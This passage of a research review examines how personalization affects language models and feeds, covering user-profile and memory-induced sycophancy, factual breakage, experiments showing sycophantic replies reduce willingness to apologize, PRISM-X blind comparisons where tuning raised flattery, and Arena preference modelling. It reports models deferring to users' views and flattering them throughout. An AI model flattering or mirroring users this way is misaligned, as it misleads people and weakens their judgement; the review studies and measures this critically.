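| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 60.0 | 77.8 → 50.4 | 100 → 46.5 |

GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned irrelevant facts about the user but lost most of its resistance to sycophancy, so a model can stop visibly referring to the user and still favor their views. Retrieved memories had a weaker effect than profiles and almost no effect on irrelevant personalization.

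Wang and colleagues also ran the stricter control, reversing the user's stated preference and leaving the rest alone, and 94.8% of answers switched to the opposite side. They also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different user profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy, while only 5.5% of the questions depended on a few particular profiles. The models seem to agree with almost any user, and the stated preference determines which side they take.

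Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant facts rose from 15.6 to 91.0 when it was asked to consider, before answering, whether it needed the user's information. The same instruction improved resistance to sycophancy less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on that measure rose from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 when it had no user information.

The scores for narrowing and sycophancy depend on a language model's judgments of what is useful or neutral. Human annotators agreed with about 85% of a sample of these judgments, but for sycophancy they saw the score and explanation before deciding whether they agreed, which makes agreement easier. Wang and colleagues also found that people's ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to the measured side effects. Someone with little money, for instance, may be glad of a shorter list that leaves out the expensive options.

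### Whether the facts change

On a factual question, the right verdict doesn't depend on who is asking. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, presented at the EMNLP conference, used multiple-choice questions with known answers and added preferences that concerned mainly how to answer, such as a liking for concise replies or practical examples. Nothing in such a preference favours a wrong answer. Their main measure is the breakage rate:

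$$\text{breakage} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions right both with and without the preference}}{\text{questions right without it}}$$

If a model gets 80 questions right without the preference and 76 of those right with it, its breakage rate is 5%. The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and 26% for the small Mistral-7B. A request for brevity can cut short the reasoning a model needs on a hard question. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions are mostly short, requests for context or examples caused more breakage than requests for brevity.

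Breakage overstates the net loss of accuracy because it ignores answers that the preference changed from wrong to right. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had just asked the same questions again. Even so, a user who sets a preference for practical examples would hardly expect it to change which answer is correct.

Okite and colleagues reduced the problem by having one model answer without seeing the user's preference and another adapt the finished answer to that preference. For Llama 3 70B, the share of questions on which the model either lost a correct answer or failed to follow the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5%.

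A model seems more likely to get a fact wrong when its memory includes the user's belief about that fact than when it includes only traits such as anxiety or having a degree. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put a plausible but misleading memory before a factual question, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) gave nine models random profiles of traits such as age, education and personality, and found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions. The two results are compatible because these profiles didn't contain claims about the answers.

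### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what people do, then tested whether people discount what such models tell them, which might limit the harm. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as commendable and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

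The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of chat discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
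|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People who got the sycophantic version also rated the quality of the answers 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats and in one of the imagined disputes, they trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor being told that the reply came from a person significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

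These are effects of the model's verdict, since the experiments did not vary the information the model had about the user. The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Some participants in the real conflicts were presumably in the right, and it may have been appropriate for them to be less willing to apologize. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, because participants took the place of someone Reddit readers had already blamed.

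If Ruth had quarrelled with a colleague and her assistant took her side, she would probably rate the assistant highly, trust it more and be slower to repair the friendship. Companies that train models on such ratings risk rewarding them for siding with the user. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

### Receptiveness and deference

A model can tell Ruth that she has buried the request for money and still be kind about it. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that common tests confuse this kindness with sycophancy. Speakers show what psychologists call conversational receptiveness when they acknowledge the other person's view, soften their claims and look for common ground while still disagreeing. Several tests of "social sycophancy" count these same features as faults.

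Researchers took human replies that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them in a more receptive tone without changing the conclusion. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher on four existing indicators of sycophancy, including validation and positivity.

They then showed 200 people pairs of original and rewritten replies. The rewrites of human comments scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. For replies by models, which were already fairly receptive, the gain was only 0.13. Among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, the gain for human comments was larger, at 1.66 points, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the preference. The participants were judging advice to a stranger, so the experiment did not test whether the posters would have listened.

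To measure deference separately from tone, Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once as the user's own account and once as a neutral account in the third person. Ignoring tone, they compared how much blame each answer placed on the user:

$$D = P(\text{more blame in the third person}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{equal blame})$$

A model whose judgments don't depend on who is asking scores 0.5. One that is easier on the user in 20 conflicts out of 100, harsher in 8 and unchanged in 72 scores 0.56. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, while GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. A model could still average 0.5 if it favours the user in some conflicts and is equally harsh in others.

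These low scores seem to conflict with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found. Isley and colleagues tested newer models, but they also used a different standard. They compared each model with itself, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared models with the verdict on Reddit. Even on posts where both the top Reddit comment and a model had blamed the poster, participants disagreed 27% of the time. A model that sides with a poster against Reddit may reach the same view when the post is in the third person. That would show consistency, though it's unclear whether a model can be sincere in any further sense. But a model that was lenient towards everyone would also score a perfect 0.5 and still give bad advice.

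Isley and colleagues' criticism applies more to some of the earlier evidence than to the rest. Jain, Cheng and their colleagues checked whether an answer found fault with the user or endorsed their actions, so a gently worded criticism should still have counted as criticism. Kelley and Riedl measured warmth and judgement separately. Profiles generally increased emotional validation and hedging, but their effect on judgement varied with the model's role. When giving personal advice, models with a profile challenged the user's framing of the problem more often than models without one. The profile did not change how models assigned responsibility in the Reddit conflicts, but it made them more open to the user's position in debates.

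Making a model more receptive can also make it more deferential. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it wrote its answer first and then rewrote it in a more receptive style, the score reached only 0.48. Okite and colleagues' remedy for factual errors also puts the judgement before the adaptation.

### When the verdict should change

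Deciding the verdict before looking at the profile works only if nothing in the profile is relevant to it. Suppose Ruth is sending her appeal to a foundation whose form requires the amount on the first page. Leaving the request to the letter's last paragraph would then do no harm, and an assistant with the form in its memory would be right to change its advice. *PersistBench* (2026) allows for this by limiting its definition of memory-induced sycophancy to questions whose answer should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs and attributes.

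A user's values can also change the right advice. Ruth may think it disrespectful to ask for money early and accept raising less as a result. The assistant can then change its recommendation, but it should still forecast that a late request will probably bring in less. If it started predicting that late requests raise just as much, it would be mirroring her. A test could score the forecast and the recommendation separately, since the forecast should be the same for a user with the opposite values.

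Xiang and colleagues sort such cases by what a model should do with a memory, and a model that treats every memory alike will get some of them wrong. A memory is not evidence on a factual question. A preference may apply only to certain tasks, so a model shouldn't leave required details out of a team report because the user likes concise writing. Facts should outweigh a preference when the two conflict, as when a user asks which of two laptops performs better and their favourite has the worse specifications. If the user has replaced an old preference, the model should follow the new one. When the user asks for a recommendation on a matter of taste, the model should use what it knows about them.

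Bhattacharjee and colleagues build a similar distinction into their judge. It doesn't treat religious beliefs or users' reports of their own feelings as claims that need proof, and it counts strongly challenging a correct claim as a separate error, called inappropriate pushback.

These distinctions also prevent a model from passing simply because it ignores its user. An assistant that ignored Ruth entirely would give the same verdict with every profile and never mirror her, but it would also ignore the foundation's form. A fair test therefore needs some questions where the verdict should stay the same and some where it should change, and the testers have to decide which is which before seeing the answers. Deciding is fairly easy for a form and much harder for a preference that Ruth might give up after some thought.

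Kelley and Riedl's GoalPref-Bench includes cases of this harder kind. In each of its 250 scenarios, a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but liking extreme workouts, and a model does well if it supports the goal. GPT-4o wrote the detailed scenarios and presented the goal as what the person really wants. Researchers would have to ask Ruth what she really wants, and she might reply that she would rather have the draft.

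## Blind comparisons by the people a model was personalized for

Ruth could say which of two answers she likes better, which neither annotators nor simulated users can determine. In a blind comparison, people judge answers written for them without knowing which model produced which, so neither a brand name nor the word "personalized" can sway them.

### Four models and 530 returning users

For PRISM-X, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues went back to the people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset in 2023. About 22 months later, 530 of the original 1,500 took part again. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, and about 42% were born in Britain or the United States.

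Each person compared four models. The first was the generic baseline, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The second was the same model after pooled tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third, the individually tuned model, added the soft tokens learned from that person's own ratings. The fourth, the prompted model, was an untuned Llama with a description of the person in its prompt. Some participants got a 70-billion-parameter version of the prompted model, and they rated it about six points lower than other participants rated the 8-billion-parameter version.

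Participants went through four rounds, talking about anything they liked, something connected to their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing, which had not been a PRISM topic. In each round they wrote one opening message, saw four replies side by side, and picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalized. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The labels changed every round so that participants couldn't carry over an opinion of "Model A".

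| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly payment, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

If people had chosen at random, each model would have been the favourite 25% of the time. The tuned models' lead did not differ significantly by topic, even for emotional wellbeing. The payments were hypothetical, since nobody could buy a subscription.

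### How much of the gain was personal

The individually tuned model gained 5.78 points on a 100-point scale. Pooled tuning, which used no information about who was asking, produced three quarters of that gain, and individual tuning added the remaining 1.46 points. The individually tuned model's lead in first choices narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the final rankings the two models were nearly level, and the individually tuned one would beat the pooled one about 51% of the time.

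Even the 1.46-point gap between the two tuned models may be an overestimate. The software sometimes failed to produce a reply, most often for the pooled model, and a failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these failures statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every round that contained a failure, the gap shrank to about 0.7 points. When they dropped every participant who had encountered one, it shrank to 0.4. The individually tuned model's lead over the generic one stayed at about six points in all three analyses.

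Reply length explains a good part of what remains. The tuned models' first replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being picked by 1.57, which would raise a 25% chance to about 34%. The next table shows each model's odds of being picked relative to the generic model's, before and after adjusting for length. A value of 1 means no difference.

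| Model | Odds of first choice | Odds of top final rank | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.78 → +3.26 |
| Pooled tuning | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.33 → +2.54 |
| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

After the adjustment for length, the two tuned models tie in the final rankings and the rating gap between them halves. The individually tuned model keeps its small lead in first choices, because the two models' first replies were equally long. The adjustment may go too far for the later measures. People write more to a model they like, so their preference causes some of the extra length of the conversation. Some people also want more detail, and longer answers are better for them.

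PRISM-X did not include a swapped-profile comparison, in which the individually tuned model runs with a stranger's soft tokens. This would have helped because the two tuned models learned from the same ratings but by different training procedures, so part of the gap between them could come from the procedure rather than from anything about the user. If people liked the model just as much with a stranger's tokens, the personal part of the gain would be zero.

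The small gap doesn't prove that individual tuning has little to offer, because the PRISM data held only about 46 ratings per person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that participants may have returned to the same subjects in the same style, which would have helped the pooled model. The prompted model's poor results are even harder to generalize, because the researchers used small open models and did not optimize the prompts. They expect prompting to work better on the strongest models, so these results are weak evidence about the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude.

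### What tuning amplified

To find out what people were rewarding, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits: specificity (concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes), relationship-seeking (the model presenting itself as a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences), opinionatedness (taking clear positions), and sycophancy.

| Trait | Change in the tuned models | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
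|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

The first column compares the two tuned models with the two untuned ones, and the second holds length and the other traits constant. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how many rating points went with each change, about 2.2 for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the traits caused the ratings. But if the estimates are roughly right, the largest part of the rewarded change was greater specificity, which most users would welcome, and a substantial part was flattery and companionship.

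This limits what a high rating can establish. Suppose Ruth rates one assistant six points above another. She may have preferred it because it named the foundation's deadline, or because it called her notes superb. Either way, the rating is good evidence of what she liked that evening. Participants also rated the wellbeing conversations within minutes of having them, before they could know whether the advice would work. Any lasting harm from the flattery would also take longer to appear.

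Flattery also built up a little within conversations. When a participant's message was one point more sycophantic towards the assistant, the tuned models' next reply scored about 0.15 points higher on sycophancy. A reply that was one point more sycophantic raised the score of the participant's next message by about 0.06 points. Most people never flattered the assistant, so this affected a minority of conversations.

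### Behaviour, and the feeling of being understood

In 72% of rounds, participants would pay most for the model they rated highest. Their behaviour matched their stated favourites much less often. The researchers recorded which model people wrote to first after the opening replies and how much they wrote to each. These signals agreed with stated favourites 30 to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance among four models.

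Kirk and colleagues take this as a warning that what people say they prefer may not match what their behaviour reveals. That may be true in general, but this study provides little behavioural evidence for it. Participants had been told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, and they sent each one about three messages. Someone might also message the worst model first to argue with it. A stronger test would be to let people stop using models over several weeks and check whether they keep using the one they rated highest.

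Asking which reply felt most personalized adds little separate evidence that the adaptation worked, because in 79% of rounds people chose the same reply as the most personalized and the most liked. The individually tuned model's odds of being chosen as most personalized were 1.62 times the generic model's, and the pooled model's were 1.51 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The pooled model had no information about the person it was talking to. The prompted model had a description of the person, but its odds were only 0.80 times those of the generic model, which had no such description.

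People apparently judged personalization largely by whether they liked the answer. If a user says that an assistant is good and that it "gets" her, counting these as two successes would probably count the same judgment twice.

The participants' views on how a model should learn about them are more informative, because they concern the method rather than the answer. After the conversations, the participants rated six learning methods for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep.

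| Method of personalization | Average acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | 36 |

Chat history scored about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. Large assistants now rely heavily on chat history, so many users may find their assistant helpful but still feel they have little control over what it infers. The participants had volunteered for two studies that collected their ratings, so they may have found ratings more acceptable than other people would.

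They also reread the instructions they had written for an ideal assistant in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. People easily agree with their own words, and 47% edited the instructions when invited to, although most of the edits were small. Still, this stability helps explain how ratings nearly two years old could remain useful.

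### Simulated users and the limits of prediction

Recruiting 530 people is slow, so developers often use simulated users instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's demographic details, stated values and wishes for AI. GPT-4o ranked the four models after either reading the person's real conversations with them or holding its own.

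To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Suppose Ruth ranks four assistants A, B, C, D, and a simulated Ruth ranks them B, A, D, C. Two of the six pairs, A and B and C and D, are in a different order in the two rankings, and the other four are in the same order, so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6$, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and random guessing averages 0.

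| Compared with the person's own ranking | Average tau | Favourite model correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| The person's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 69% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

The 0.57 measures how consistent people are with themselves. They ranked and rated the models in the same round, yet their rankings and ratings agreed on the order of only about 79% of pairs. The figures for the simulated users were about 61% and 56%.

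People's consistency with themselves sets a practical ceiling for judging how well any method predicts their individual preferences. A score of 0.50 would be excellent by this standard, though it would look mediocre against a perfect 1. The ceiling is approximate because people make mistakes in both their ratings and their rankings, so a method that made no mistakes could match the rankings slightly better than the ratings do. The ceiling would be lower if it accounted for people changing their minds over days or weeks.

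Averaged over everyone, the model strengths estimated from simulated users correlated with those from the real participants at 0.99 for the version that read real conversations and 0.98 for the other. But a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models. The version that read real conversations also wrongly ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, which is the only comparison that isolates individual tuning.

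Averages can be right even when individual predictions are poor, because many errors cancel out. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order so that each model was first equally often, which mostly removed the bias from the average. But in any single round, the order could determine which model "Ruth" liked. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the model on the far right.

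The simulated users also didn't talk like people. Their messages scored 2.3 on a 10-point scale of naturalness, compared with 7.3 for the humans' messages. They favoured well-worn topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while the human conversations included abortion, immigration and recent news. When a simulated user became more flattering, the tuned models became slightly less flattering in the next reply, whereas with people they became more flattering. A developer who used these simulations to check for escalating flattery would have missed it. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulation methods may do better, but each would need the same comparison with real people.

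### Whether one leaderboard suits everybody

PRISM-X compared versions of one small model. People also differ in which major models they prefer, and the site Arena has collected many votes on this. Visitors submit a question, vote on two anonymous answers, and then learn which models wrote them. The public leaderboard combines everyone's votes, so its ranking may not suit a particular person.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, built separate rankings for the 115 users in an Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. They did this in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, adjusts two models' scores after each vote. The Bradley–Terry method gives every model a strength $\beta$ and finds the strengths that best explain all the votes together, assuming that

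$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\beta_a}{\beta_a + \beta_b}$$

A model with strength 3 would then beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.

The individual rankings correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 on average under Elo, but at only 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users. They regard Bradley–Terry as the more sensitive method and suspect that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the overall one.

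I doubt this explanation. Each person's Elo scores came only from that person's votes, so other people's tastes couldn't have affected them. Whatever agreement was found using Elo must come from individuals voting somewhat like the crowd.

Sparse data is a more likely reason for the 0.04. Users averaged 59 questions each, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times and the least active users saw it two or three times. Bradley–Terry can rank a model first because it won its only two comparisons, so even a user who shared the crowd's tastes exactly could get a strange ranking. Elo ratings change more gradually, since a win between two evenly rated models moves each by only 16 points in this study.

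The researchers could check each user's self-consistency, much as PRISM-X does, by splitting the user's votes in half, ranking the models from each half, and measuring how well the two rankings agree. If a user's two rankings correlate at only 0.04, they are mostly noise and can't show that the user differs from anyone else.

Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence that the differences are real. Using the topics and style of a person's questions, they predicted that person's Elo scores with 35% less error than by assuming average tastes. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose their prediction model's design based on how well it performed on those same people, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

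### Estimating tastes from Arena votes

A larger study avoids ranking models for each person. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 128,317 Arena votes on 105 models to estimate how widely tastes vary across the population. In outline, their choice model gives an answer from model $m$ this value for user $i$:

$$V = \beta_i \cdot x + \delta_m - w_i\,L(s)$$

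Here $x$ lists thirteen features of style, such as length, tables, emoji and links, and $\beta_i$ is how much the user likes each one. The term $\delta_m$ is the model's general appeal. An LLM judge scored each answer's accuracy $s$ from 0 to 10. $L(s)$ is the loss from falling short of 10, and $w_i$ is how much the user minds. The full version also lets tastes depend on the question and on a few attributes of the model. If the user doesn't reject both answers, the probability of choosing A over B is

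$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

For the average user, an accuracy score of 7 lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.29, so a perfect answer beats an otherwise identical one scored 7 about 57% of the time. An answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 about 73% of the time, so voters penalize serious errors much more than small ones. Tastes in style vary so much that the average can mislead. With an average user, an answer with a table wins 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without one. Only 9% of users prefer shorter answers.

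Fradkin and colleagues then drew 1,000 imaginary users from the estimated range of tastes. Unlike the simulated users in PRISM-X, these are sets of numbers. Ten models answered each of 4,916 questions, and a program called a router chose which answer to show. They compared this with always showing the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for an average user.

| Which answer the user gets | Predicted win rate against Gemini | Average benchmark score of the chosen models |
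|---|---|---|
| Always Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 70 |
| The best of ten for an average user | 54% | 68 |
| The best of ten for this user | 65% | 63 |

Knowing the user's tastes helped more than knowing only the question. If each user had to keep one model for everything, 53% would be better off with a model other than Gemini. Part of the 65% win rate comes from having ten answers to choose from, but matching on the user's tastes still won 61% of the time when all ten answers came from Gemini. The original router won 60% of the time after learning tastes from 40 simulated choices.

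The models chosen for individuals had lower benchmark scores, so people's preferences partly diverge from what capability tests measure. Users did not necessarily get worse answers, because differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy. The rest is variation among answers from the same model. A user who asks for a recipe also loses little if the model is weaker at competition mathematics. But a company that routed people purely by taste would tend to send them to less capable models, and could still report higher satisfaction.

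The estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight needs even more care, because it assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. A statistical model in which 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the votes equally well. A model with three groups of users fits better than either. In it, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, while 17% care about it more than five times as much as the average user. The judge also makes mistakes. A second LLM judge placed answers in the same broad band of accuracy 81% of the time, but confirmed only 46% of the middling scores.

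Voters also can't penalize errors they don't notice. If Ruth prefers a fluent answer that gets the rules on charity tax relief wrong, her vote would be the same whether she didn't care about accuracy or couldn't tell that the answer was wrong. If she couldn't tell, pointing out the mistake would probably change her vote, and an assistant that had learned from her votes would have learned a preference she would reject.

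Nobody voted on the routers' choices, so the 65% is a prediction. It also assumes that each person's tastes stay the same. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the estimates don't use those links. If Ruth wants a table on Monday and plain prose on Tuesday, the method can't distinguish her from two people with fixed and opposite tastes. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that repeated choices by the same people over a longer period would distinguish changing tastes from differences between people.

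They also personalized through the prompt, turning each imaginary user's strongest tastes into up to four instructions, such as keeping answers short or leaving out emoji. Gemini's answers with these instructions beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time. As a control, they scored the same answers by other users' tastes and found no gain on average, so the benefit was specific to the user.

In PRISM-X, by contrast, prompting did worse than no personalization. The later study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the small Llama in PRISM-X, and a direct instruction about length is easier to follow than a paragraph about someone's life. The scoring also favoured the later study. Its instructions and scores came from the same estimated tastes, so a model that followed the instructions was likely to score well, whereas PRISM-X had real people judge the responses.

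Links account for 42% of the gain from the instructions, more than any other feature. The choice model counts a link in an answer's favor whether or not it works, and Fradkin and colleagues note that some of the added links may not work. If Ruth likes links, an answer with a dead link to a foundation's application form scores as well as one with a working link, although only the working link would help her apply.

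## Experiments that compare what people choose with what they endorse

Ruth's choices alone don't show what she would endorse, so researchers can build one system around what people are drawn to and another around what they wish they were drawn to. They can then randomly assign people to one of the systems and ask both groups about their experience.

### Articles people want and articles they would like to want

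*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment of this kind, which used news articles. It defines a person's ideal preference as the one the person would like to have. For example, someone may be drawn to sensational opinion pieces and still wish they preferred careful reporting. An ideal preference is close to a reflective preference, except that participants received no extra information or time to think.

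The researchers first trained models to predict both kinds of preference. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about articles and rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers picked ten articles with large gaps between the actual and ideal ratings. For each, they trained one model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating, using only a person's read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42 articles.

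In the main study, 6,488 new participants answered those two questions about the 42 articles, and the software recommended one of the remaining ten. A random draw determined whether this was the article the models predicted the person would want most, the one they predicted the person would ideally want most, or a random article. Participants rated the recommendation and chose between reading it and getting a random article from the ten. They then read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, because otherwise only people who were already keen would have judged it.

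The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main analysis covers only the 2,504 people in the actual and ideal conditions whose two recommendations would have differed. For this group, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model a story about a paternity scandal.

| Measure (ratings from 1 to 7) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
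|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
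| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant. A company that judged the systems by clicks or by how much people enjoyed the article would choose the first one, but people who got the ideal recommendation felt better off and thought they had spent their time better. The model of a reflective and an impulsive system predicts this kind of split between engagement and benefit.

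It is less clear how much of the benefit came from personalization. In the training data, the article that the software chose as each person's ideal got an average ideal rating of 68.3 out of 100. Giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65.1. For actual preferences, the figures were 59.1 and 52.5, so personalization added about twice as many points for actual preferences as for ideal ones. The main experiment had no condition in which everyone got the same article, chosen for its high ideal ratings. That article might have produced much of the benefit, as pooled tuning did in PRISM-X.

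Among people in the training data whose two recommendations would have differed, moving from the actual to the ideal article lowered actual wanting by only 4.4 points and raised ideal wanting by 14.8 points. Commercial feeds can choose from millions of posts and have years of behaviour to learn from, so they can presumably find something far more tempting than the articles in this experiment. If they stopped showing such posts, users might lose more enjoyment than this experiment suggests, and the company might lose more clicks.

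Each participant read only one article, and someone who is glad to have read one worthy article may be tired of them by the tenth. Nobody checked whether the readers of finance tips went on to save money. The payments were hypothetical. In a pilot study, almost half the participants would have paid nothing, and the researchers capped answers at $15 a month because they thought it unlikely that anyone would pay much more than the price of a comparable news subscription.

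Social desirability is a more serious problem. People know that reading about saving for retirement is supposed to be a better use of time than reading celebrity gossip, so they may give the respectable answer when asked whether an article made them "better off". The design reduces this risk somewhat, because each person judged only one recommendation and couldn't favour the worthy article by comparison. Participants were also willing to say they had enjoyed the ideal article less. But a rating of time well spent only measures how someone felt about the article a few minutes later.

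### What people want from feeds they already use

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the algorithm Twitter already used to rank tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person whether they wanted to be shown more tweets like each one.

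Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so what people did differed most clearly from what they said they wanted on political tweets. An average over all tweets would have hidden this difference. A personalized assistant could likewise look good across a thousand ordinary requests and still fail in the few divergence cases.

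The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They left readers angrier and with a lower opinion of their political opponents, though slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A system that gives people what they say they want can therefore mirror their opinions just as a system trained on clicks can. The researchers avoided most of this effect by breaking ties in favour of less hostile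 tweets, but they chose that rule themselves rather than taking it from the users.

The pool had only twenty tweets, and the algorithm had already selected about half of them for engagement, so people may have rejected the other side's tweets because few were civil. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Some kinds of engagement may be better evidence than others of what people value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each user. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30 for how well they matched the users' values, but the algorithm's choice of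 which posts to promote went slightly against those values, scoring −0.15.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party), but replies hardly matched them at all (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). According to code the company published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm then shows people more such posts.

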